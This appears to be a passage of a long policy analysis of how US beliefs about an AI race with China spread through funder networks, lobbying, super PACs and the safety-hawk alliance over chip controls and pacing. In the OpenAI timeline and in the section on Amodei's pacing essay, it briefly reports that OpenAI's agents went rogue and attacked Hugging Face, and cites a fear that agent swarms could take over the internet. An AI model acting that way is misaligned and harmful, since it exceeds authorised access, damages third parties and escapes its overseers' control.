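Both sides could be right, because a funder that gives no instructions may still affect policy by increasing the number of people in Washington who think AI is important. A researcher could test whether Horizon also changes what those people think about China by surveying applicants before selection and again two years later, then comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

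Horizon's finances also show how hard it can be to record a funding tie accurately. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, based on tax filings. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through two organisations that pass on money for other donors, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If all $14 million were Moskovitz's money, which nobody has shown, his share would be about 86%. The Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund also supports Horizon. Joe Lonsdale co-founded the defence contractor Palantir, so this could be a tie between the Biden-era and Trump-era clusters, but a mapper would have to confirm that the fund is his before recording the tie.

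Dates also rule out some of the influence that the ties alone might suggest. As of November 2023, Horizon's first fellows, the class of 2022, had only recently finished their first year, so they had barely started, if at all, when the original chip controls came out. Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls". Given the date, he presumably meant the wider rules issued that month, not the original ones.

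### The investors and companies around Trump

The Trump-era cluster consists mostly of businesses. Transformer names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir. One place they meet is the Hill & Valley Forum, an annual gathering of technology executives and members of Congress. The forum first met in March 2023 to combat Chinese influence on American technology, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Jacob Helberg, then at Palantir, co-founded the forum.

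Several members of the cluster have changed jobs since 2025, so older maps are out of date.

| Person | Business tie | Government role and latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Former PayPal executive, investor in Palantir and xAI | White House AI adviser until March 2026, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council |
| Sriram Krishnan | Former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz | White House AI policy adviser until mid-2026, then an outside adviser |
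| Michael Kratsios | Former managing director at Scale AI | Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, in post in June 2026 |
| Jacob Helberg | Adviser to Palantir's chief executive | Under Secretary of State for economic growth, in post in May 2026 |
| JD Vance | Former principal at Thiel's firm Mithril, $15 million from Thiel for his 2022 Senate race | Vice President |

Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down, moves to advisory role* covers Sacks's move, and Bloomberg's *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role* covers Krishnan's. IANS's *AI must be demystified, says White House official* (2026) is the source for Kratsios's post. Transformer is the source for the other posts and the business ties.

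People who leave office can keep their influence. After Sacks stepped down, he persuaded Trump to delay an executive order on government access to new AI models, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. Developers were originally to give the government access up to 90 days before release, but the order Trump signed in June 2026 reduced this to up to 30 days. Elon Musk, who had also left government, spoke to Trump by phone about the same order. A list of current officials would omit both men, who face fewer conflict-of-interest rules outside government.

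Some of the newer appointments come from outside the cluster. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Kirsten Davies, the incoming national cyber director, was the Pentagon's chief information officer and before that a security executive at companies including Unilever, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. But Clayton's group is relying on the council Sacks leads for its study of AI risks, Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports. Trump has also nominated a Palantir security officer, Michael LoSapio, to run the government's main cybersecurity agency, though the nomination has run into trouble in the Senate.

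### Measuring the overlap

A small worked example includes the three people Transformer names from *WIRED*'s account of the controls and the five in the table above. Under a strict definition, two people have a tie if both worked for or advised the same organisation outside government. A looser definition also counts investments and links to the same investor's companies.

The three Biden-era officials form three pairs, all linked by CSET, so the density is 100%. The five Trump-era officials form ten pairs. None shares an employer in these records, so the density is zero under the strict rule. Under the loose rule, Sacks, Helberg and Vance are all connected to one another through Thiel and Palantir, which links three of the ten pairs, a density of 30%.

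*WIRED* singled out people who had overlapped at CSET, so its selection was bound to show close ties and is not evidence that the Biden-era network was much tighter. A selection based on roles would also include Estevez, who ran the bureau that issued the controls, and Sullivan, who set out their aim. These sources record no earlier job outside government that either man shared with the others.

| Group | Pairs | Tied, strict rule | Tied, loose rule |
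|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan | 3 | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) |
| The same three with Estevez and Sullivan | 10 | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) |
| Sacks, Krishnan, Kratsios, Helberg, Vance | 10 | 0 (0%) | 3 (30%) |

Adding two people cuts the density from 100% to 30%, and changing the definition of a tie raises it from zero to 30% in the Trump-era group. With so few people, the result depends on who is included and how a tie is defined. The map also depends heavily on single careers, since only Matheny's connects the National Security Commission on AI to the think tank CSET. Full CVs would probably add ties in both groups, because journalists tend to mention only the jobs relevant to their story.

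Even an accurate density of 30% would not be unusual, because specialists in a subject have often worked in the same few places. Suppose that, without any coordination or favouritism in hiring, one institution trained half of a field's specialists and ten others trained 5% each. Two specialists picked at random would come from the same place with probability 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275, or about 28% of the time. Three would all come from the same place about 13% of the time.

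Some evidence suggests that expertise in AI policy really was scarce. When Zwetsloot was recruiting for CSET in 2019, he met many people who understood the technology but had no policy experience, and knew of very few programmes that could provide it. The government is still short of specialists. Its AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

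A researcher needs a comparison with another technical policy field before calling the overlap unusual. Nuclear export policy would be a reasonable choice because it also combines technical knowledge with national security and relies on a small group of specialists. The researcher would pick a nuclear export rule, select officials by the same roles, search their careers over the same number of years and compare the density of ties in the two groups. Biosecurity would be a worse comparison because Horizon places fellows there too, and some of the same funders and people would appear in both groups.

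No comparison of this kind appears to exist for AI policy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are, but it studies researchers, so it can't provide a baseline for officials.

Scarce expertise would explain the overlap without favouritism, but it wouldn't make the experts' opinions independent.

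### Whether people with ties share beliefs

The two clusters disagree about chips, which is the strongest evidence against inferring people's beliefs from a map of their ties. The Biden-era cluster wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own, and he oversaw a loosening of the restrictions. Both groups describe their goal as winning the race.

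Views on chips have also changed within months. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company proposed letting China have the best American chips, according to Phenomenal World (2025). By that October the consensus was breaking down. The officials' past jobs hadn't changed, so they can't explain the shift.

Members of the same cluster also disagree. Helberg was on the congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, while Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Coefficient Giving, the Biden-era funder, also funds criticism of the race. It is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article that attacks the race narrative and names the foundation's grantees among those who spread it. The funding is a reason for caution when using Transformer's map, but the article suggests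 that grantees don't simply repeat their funder's beliefs.

People in the AI safety community have also disagreed about Horizon's fellows. *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, a forum post, warned that many in the community wrongly assumed the fellows shared their fear of existential risk, and that some fellows were working against efforts to reduce it. Its author later added that other people had reported different experiences with a minority of Horizon people. A reply in *Samin's Shortform* said that some fellows certainly hold such views and some do not. These are personal impressions, but they come from people who presumably wanted the fellows as allies.

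People in both clusters believe the US is in a race with China, and the clusters seem to share few members or funders. Their agreement may still have a common source, since people in both had heard about China's 2017 plan and worked in Washington, where both parties already saw China as a rival. Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on American technology, so his support doesn't strengthen the case for reaching AGI first. A few people in the Trump-era cluster, such as Helberg, support that case, and some oppose it.

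### How a belief could pass along the ties

Beliefs can still spread through such ties, as may happen in the AI safety community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found a close-knit network with its own jargon that relied heavily on trust and reputation. They also thought a fairly small group had outsized influence on policy, and warned of an epistemic monoculture, in which everyone reasons the same way and so makes the same errors.

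Relying on reputation could start an information cascade, although members of the community also argue publicly on its forums, where they can see one another's reasons. The study was about AI safety and didn't measure anyone's views on China. Most of the officials behind the chip controls were not members of the community in any obvious sense.

Tracking the spread of jargon is one way to test whether the network carried ideas into government. Transformer reports that the terms "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. At least one idea can be traced from a think tank to a lab, because Dario Amodei of Anthropic credited a RAND draft for his "entente strategy", in which a group of democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips.

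A researcher could search speeches, memos and testimony for the first time each official used one of these phrases. If officials with earlier ties to CSET or RAND used them well before similar officials without such ties, the network probably helped to spread them. If both groups began using them in the same few months after ChatGPT appeared, they may all have been reacting to the same news. Using a phrase would show only that an official had come across the idea, so the researcher would also need to check whether the official's position on China changed afterwards.

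## Separating social pressure from commercial interest

People who gain from a claim may repeat it without any pressure from colleagues, whether or not they believe it. A company that wants to win a contract or avoid a rule can tell officials that America must beat China. If enough companies do this, the result looks like a consensus, even if none of them influenced the others.

People with a commercial interest in a claim may still sincerely believe it. Soon after Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay on the race to superintelligence, he launched a hedge fund that now manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. It invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, so he probably believed his forecast that AI would need far more energy and computing power. But those investments pay off if American companies keep building, whatever China does, so they show little about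 whether he believed what he wrote about China.

AGI may also suit investors because nobody can check the promises about it yet. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that such vague, distant promises sustain investment and attention for longer than ordinary hype does. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure whether these promises changed any investor's mind.

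### How companies have used the race argument

Within a year of China's 2017 AI plan, companies were citing Chinese competition to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, his prepared notes also warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Transformer describes his jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier as a stunt to court the Chinese government.

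Opponents of California's SB 1047 used the same argument in 2024. The bill would have required AI companies to safety-test powerful models before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

OpenAI used the argument even more widely in its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan. The submission opened by warning that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that every policy proposal mentioned it, including those for faster data-centre construction and more government use of AI. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI also wanted relief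 from state AI bills. Looser copyright rules would save OpenAI money even if China had no AI industry, so its request for them is poor evidence of what the company believes about China.

OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in place of state rules. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, suggested that companies could let a federal testing body review their models in return for protection from liability and from state rules, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Google also asked for federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones.

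Lobbyists linked the moratorium on state AI regulation to the AI race with China. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium that May, but Congress did not enact it. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race the same year. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

The companies' investors and executives then turned to elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network built around super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Statements at the launch attacked policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported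 that the network planned to advertise on subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if that meant not mentioning AI, so voters may have heard little of the argument about China.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its rival Public First, which wants stricter rules, reported spending more than $63 million. Totals differ by source, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

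Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. On the other side, Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the Public First network, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Companies and executives who say that America must lead China therefore funded both sides of the fight over regulation.

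Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many were running in safe seats, so the number is weak evidence of influence. The group's clearest success was in a New York primary, where it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law. He lost despite about $15 million in support from Public First.

Defence companies have used the race to argue for spending rather than lighter rules. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after he attended Trump's 2025 inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive makes similar warnings, has won defence contracts worth up to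 $10 billion. The warnings didn't necessarily win these contracts, since the Pentagon may have just wanted the products. Procurement records would be better evidence of why it awarded them.

### Why race talk works against regulation

The law professor Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that talk of a race turns a policy choice with several reasonable answers into a question of national survival. A senator who accepts that framing will find it hard to defend any rule that might cause delays, whatever its benefits.

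Abiri points out that the case for dropping safety rules depends on more than the existence of a race. The rules have to slow companies enough to matter, the speed gained by dropping them has to produce a lasting lead, and winning the race has to add more security than poorly supervised AI takes away. Someone who believes the race is real can still reject any of these premises and support strict regulation.

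He has some evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the top American model was 9.3% ahead of its closest Chinese rival in January 2024, but only 1.7% ahead by February 2025. But users' preferences among chatbots are weak evidence of who would reach AGI first.

Abiri also thinks the argument survives because it serves companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. The submissions he quotes show how companies use the argument, but they can't establish the companies' reasons for using it.

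The companies give other reasons for opposing state laws. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) said a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked readers to imagine winning the space race under state-by-state limits on transistors. The complaint has some basis, since Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills pending in state legislatures in March 2025. Leading the Future says it supports consumer protection and wants one national framework. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a different argument to Congress in 2023, that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values.

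The complaint about a patchwork of state laws doesn't depend on China, because a single national law would be simpler to follow even without a foreign rival. One way to check the companies' sincerity is to see whether they would support a strict national law, which would remove the patchwork but still impose costs on them. A company that cared mainly about consistency should be willing to accept that.

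### What each explanation predicts

If commercial interest drives people's positions, those positions should follow revenue and change when a market opens or a rule becomes expensive. If social pressure drives them, people should agree with those around them and change their minds after moving to a new employer or when colleagues object. If evidence drives them, people should change their minds in response to new facts, and those with opposing interests should shift their views in the same direction.

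To use the test, a researcher dates each change of position and checks what had changed shortly before. The most useful cases are those where the explanations predict different positions, such as when a company supports a policy likely to cost it money. The researcher should write down what position commercial interest predicts before looking at the actual one, because almost any position can seem profitable in hindsight.

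Nvidia and Anthropic both invoke the race with China but want opposite chip policies. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". In May 2025 it expected new restrictions to cost it about $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. Anthropic wants tighter controls, and Amodei has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Anthropic also gives safety reasons for the controls. Because it sells access to AI models, the controls cost it no chip sales and may hold back its Chinese competitors.

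Both positions are what we would expect from commercial interest. But a company's line of business isn't enough to predict its position. OpenAI also sells access to models, yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised chip controls, which had complicated the company's expansion abroad, Jacobs reports in *Sam Altman steps into political power vacuum after Musk breaks with Trump*. A fair prediction would also have to consider where each company planned to build and sell.

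The other explanations also remain possible. Anthropic's views resembled those of Biden's officials, while Nvidia's resembled those of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as we would expect if social pressure shaped them. Both companies can see much the same public evidence, but they may weigh it differently because they disagree about how much a lead in AI would matter.

The comparison is better evidence about the word "race". Samm Sacks, a New America fellow, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, lobbyists have a reason to mention the race whatever they are lobbying for, and whether or not they believe in it, so the number of companies that mention it is poor evidence that the race exists.

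**OpenAI** is a better test because its position on regulation changed.

| Date | OpenAI's position | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Voluntary federal cooperation and relief from state laws | The White House was collecting proposals for its Action Plan |
| August 2025 | State rules should match national standards | Brockman helped launch Leading the Future that month |
| June 2026 | A federal framework that builds on state safety laws | States had begun passing similar safety laws |
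| August 2026 | California should add rules to SB 53, its 2025 AI safety law | OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national safety rules | OpenAI staff had objected to Brockman's political donations |

OpenAI says it changed its position because of new facts. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the company was concerned that AI could speed up its own development, and that the announcement came after some of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. The Hugging Face attack can't have started the shift, because OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had proposed a federal framework on 3 June. But the attack may have persuaded the company to ask for mandatory rules three months later.

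Commercial interest is harder to assess. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) notes that federal requirements could hurt profits by slowing the release of new models, so on revenue alone we would expect OpenAI to oppose them. But the requirements would also bind its competitors, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that the company's motives might be mixed. Public opinion was also turning against the industry. In an exit poll that November, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. A company preparing to sell shares to the public might rather have a law it helped shape than a harsher one later.

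The direct evidence of social pressure concerns Brockman's donations. He had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but backed out after employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he wrote that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here". The pressure worked against the deregulation campaign, and nothing in these accounts suggests it changed anyone's view of China.

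In October, the Brockmans' first $25 million was still helping to elect opponents of AI restrictions, while OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money personally, so a researcher should record the company's position and its president's donations separately.

The sequence fits OpenAI's stated reasons, but it also fits a company adapting to public anger and laws it could no longer prevent. Support for a specific bill that would delay one of OpenAI's own releases would be stronger evidence for the stated reasons. OpenAI had once cited Chinese competition as a reason for light regulation. It now supported binding rules but still wanted American leadership. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane describes the goal as a "US-led global framework".

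### Critics have interests too

The same questions apply to people who doubt the race. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links to Anthropic. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where the journalist who wrote Transformer's article on the race is in residence. Anthropic pays for much of the campaign for stricter rules and competes with the companies whose executives and investors fund the other side. Nvidia can sell more chips to China if officials stop believing in a race to AGI.

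Abiri works at Peking University, so a reader who discounts American companies' arguments because of their interests should consider his employer too. But his article also accuses Beijing of using competition to justify looser AI rules, which someone trying to please Chinese officials would be unlikely to do.

Knowing who funds a critic helps readers decide which claims to check first. They can easily verify Transformer's count of the references to China in OpenAI's submission because the document is public. Transformer's conclusion that the race is overstated depends on evidence about what China is doing, and readers have to judge that evidence separately from the funding.

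## Examining the alliance of AI safety advocates and China hawks

Many people who worry about losing control of advanced AI support the same chip controls as people who worry about Chinese power. Hawks want to keep chips from China because AI could strengthen its economy and armed forces. Safety advocates who back the controls hope a bigger American lead would give American labs time to be careful. If the two groups reached this policy separately, their agreement would be some evidence that it is sound.

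### How a lead is supposed to buy time

Chips appeal to both groups as a means of control. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives leverage to anyone trying to restrain it. The same supply chain gives Washington leverage over Beijing. The Cairo Review traces both the chip controls and the worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 to this idea, known as compute governance.

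Dario Amodei of Anthropic explained the safety argument most fully in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. It has four steps:

1. If the United States and China are level, each has good reason to keep pushing ahead, and neither can afford to slow down.
2. American labs could slow down together because one law can bind them all. No law binds both countries, and Amodei doubted that a treaty would achieve much, though he wanted governments to try.
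3. A country with a lead can afford to use some of it. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front.
4. A country can get such a lead by building faster or by holding its rival back. Building faster leaves less time for care, whereas export controls widen the gap without that cost.

Amodei called this his best guess and said it might prove futile. The argument also works only if someone uses the lead to slow down, which he didn't spell out. Chip controls may give labs room to slow down, but they don't make any lab do it. Hawks and safety advocates can therefore agree until the lead exists. After that, hawks will want to keep it, while safety advocates will want to give up some of it to slow down.

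### Amodei's case from 2024 to 2026

Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" set out his "entente strategy", which includes denying chips to rivals. He then argued for stronger controls in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, whom OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* identifies as a former deputy national security adviser.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei described two possible worlds for 2026 and 2027. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China could get them, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI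 can help build better AI, they might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

Amodei added that he wanted to deny authoritarian countries military dominance, but that they should still share in AI's benefits for science and medicine. The essay doesn't mention using the lead to slow down, so a China hawk with no interest in AI safety could have endorsed it.

Amodei gave the safety reason soon afterwards, in the ChinaTalk interview. He had warned publicly in 2017 that a race could end in a safety catastrophe. He told ChinaTalk that he had also long thought it very important for America to stay ahead, but was only now talking about it. If so, he had feared both a race and America falling behind for some time, and had not changed his mind, though outsiders have only his word for it.

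Anthropic took the request to Congress that December, with Tarun Chhabra (2025), one of the officials behind the 2022 controls, as its witness. He told senators that the one point they should remember from the hearing was about access to advanced chips. He also criticised the Biden administration, in which he had served, for acting too slowly.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two scenarios. In the one Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also expects talks with China about AI safety to go best when America has a large lead.

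But in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, nobody uses the US lead to slow down. The lead is still growing in 2028, and American labs are releasing far more capable models. Anthropic makes three recommendations: close the gaps in the chip controls, stop Chinese labs from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs), and export more American AI. None involves slowing down. The lead does give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for frontier AI, but Anthropic doesn't say how many months of delay those rules might cause.

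Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and prefers to describe an ongoing contest. Yet it expects an advantage in computing power to compound into "a durable lead in AI itself", and hawks who believe in a decisive strategic advantage would mostly agree.

Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed to use some of the time. He gave two reasons for the change. AI had started to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

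Amodei's plan has three steps. Frontier labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He also stressed that pacing progress doesn't mean halting training.

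The same essay called for an end to US sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). So the safety argument and the hawks' demands now appeared in one document.

### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them. He hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than today's lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about seven months behind, or about nine counting models that American labs haven't yet released. If America used only a quarter of its lead, as in Amodei's 2025 example, it could slow down by about two months.

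His rule assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their speed while American labs slowed. The ChinaTalk article disputes this, because Chinese labs make some of their progress by following closely behind American ones. They distil American models, buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and pick up techniques that others have already proven.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that American labs give up *s* months of progress, and that Chinese labs lose a fraction *d* of that amount because they have less to copy. The lead shrinks by *s*(1 − *d*). A lead of *L* months is therefore gone when *s* reaches:

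*L* / (1 − *d*)

If American labs have a seven-month lead and Chinese labs lose no progress, the limit is seven months, which is Amodei's rule. If Chinese labs lose half as much progress as American ones, the limit is 14 months.

The value of *d* is uncertain and would depend on how the slowdown worked. If labs kept building at the same speed but held each model back for another six months, Chinese labs would also wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. If the government limited the labs' computing power or their use of AI in research, ChinaTalk expects America to lose a good part of its lead but probably not all. Delaying releases would sacrifice less of the lead partly because it doesn't pace development. The labs would still build more capable systems in private, so the delay would do little about the self-improvement that worries Amodei.

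Stopping distillation would lengthen the lead, but it would also reduce *d*, because Chinese labs would have less reason to slow down when American labs did. The ChinaTalk article estimates, from scarce evidence about distillation, that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. In the formula, a 14-month lead with *d* at zero allows the same slowdown as a seven-month lead with *d* at one half. Anyone who wants a longer lead in order to slow down should therefore check whether the measures that lengthen it would also allow a longer slowdown.

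Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI who studies Chinese AI, that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked people there how large a lead would be enough, none seemed to have a clear answer. She inferred from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Amodei also writes in his essay that the lead should be as large as possible, a target no lead can meet because it could always be larger.

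Qian's evidence is a handful of conversations on one trip, and the people she met may not be typical. But policy analysts tend to count months gained. For example, the title of *ChinaTalk's Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives the effect of the November 2026 rule about rented computing power in months. Without a target, nobody can say when America has gained enough months to start using them.

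Qian thinks six popular beliefs about China's advantages in AI make any measured US lead feel too small. The beliefs concern talent, electricity, data, commercialisation, the use of open-weight models (which anyone can download), and the adoption of AI across the economy. She argues that people mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and a few examples for the whole picture.

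**Talent.** People point to well-known researchers who have returned to China, but Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs also pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. But Qian's figure leaves out people who never went abroad, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that more and more top researchers who studied in China are staying there to work.

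China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Spare power can keep less efficient chips running, but it can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

Chinese surveillance produces a lot of raw data, but Chinese and American labs initially train their models on much the same internet data, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Labs also increasingly improve their models through post-training, a later stage that needs specialised data. Qian cites an estimate that post-training would rise from about 5% of computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026.

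She thinks talent and electricity are unlikely to matter much during a slowdown. This is more convincing for a six-month slowdown than for one lasting several years, which would give China time to build more chip factories and train more researchers.

The choice of measure also affects how large the lead looks. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that the best American and Chinese models differ by only 2.7% in overall performance. A gap of a few percentage points and a gap of seven months can describe the same models, but the first makes the lead sound much riskier to give up.

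### Whether the controls make a slowdown harder

The main objection to the safety argument is that denying chips to China hardens the rivalry, which makes both governments less willing to slow down. Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay give this some support. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry criticised the essay within two days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the state newspaper China Daily said that Amodei and the executives who backed him wanted to blunt China's AI advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

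Global Times quoted several commentators to the same effect. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said that each wanted the others to. The newspaper's experts also saw containment in the position of Amodei's opponent Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, who had refused to slow down because he said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Since they interpreted both a call to slow down and a refusal to do so as containment, it's hard to imagine an American position that they wouldn't interpret the same way.

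Commentators in Chinese state newspapers are not independent sources on what Chinese leaders think. But they had to guess at only some of Amodei's motives, because he had openly asked Washington to withhold chips from China. China Daily also called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese regulators have warned that AI may go beyond human control. So Chinese readers could share some of Amodei's fears and still reject a plan that would keep their country behind.

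Beijing can also retaliate. It could restrict exports of rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones, and American data centres rely on many Chinese components, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

Pressure might instead help to produce an agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so America must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. This conflicts with how Amodei would use chip controls. A threat gives China a reason to sign only if America would hold back in return. If the controls are meant to keep America's lead as large as possible, Washington can't offer to relax them without defeating their purpose.

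Amodei's side replies that a slowdown is politically impossible without a lead. He told ChinaTalk that opponents of American AI legislation were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would "just jump ahead and beat us". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the same point, saying that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours.

So far a lead has not been enough to persuade the politicians who matter. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed the slowdown while saying that America was ahead of China. A lead could still be necessary, since Johnson's objection would be harder to answer if Chinese models were level with American ones. But someone who thinks that every month counts when the lead is six months could easily say the same when it is eighteen. The reply would have better support if officials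 became more open to pacing after the measured gap widened.

### Disagreement among safety advocates

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". As quoted in *AI Futures Project's How to pace the US frontier*, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. International coordination is the last of Amodei's three steps, although he says the steps need not happen in order.

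The signers have some differences of opinion that their signatures don't show. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi reports that Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, said he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. AI Futures Project, which wants to minimise existential risk, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. Someone could sign the letter with either aim, so the number of signatures doesn't show how much slowing the signers would accept.

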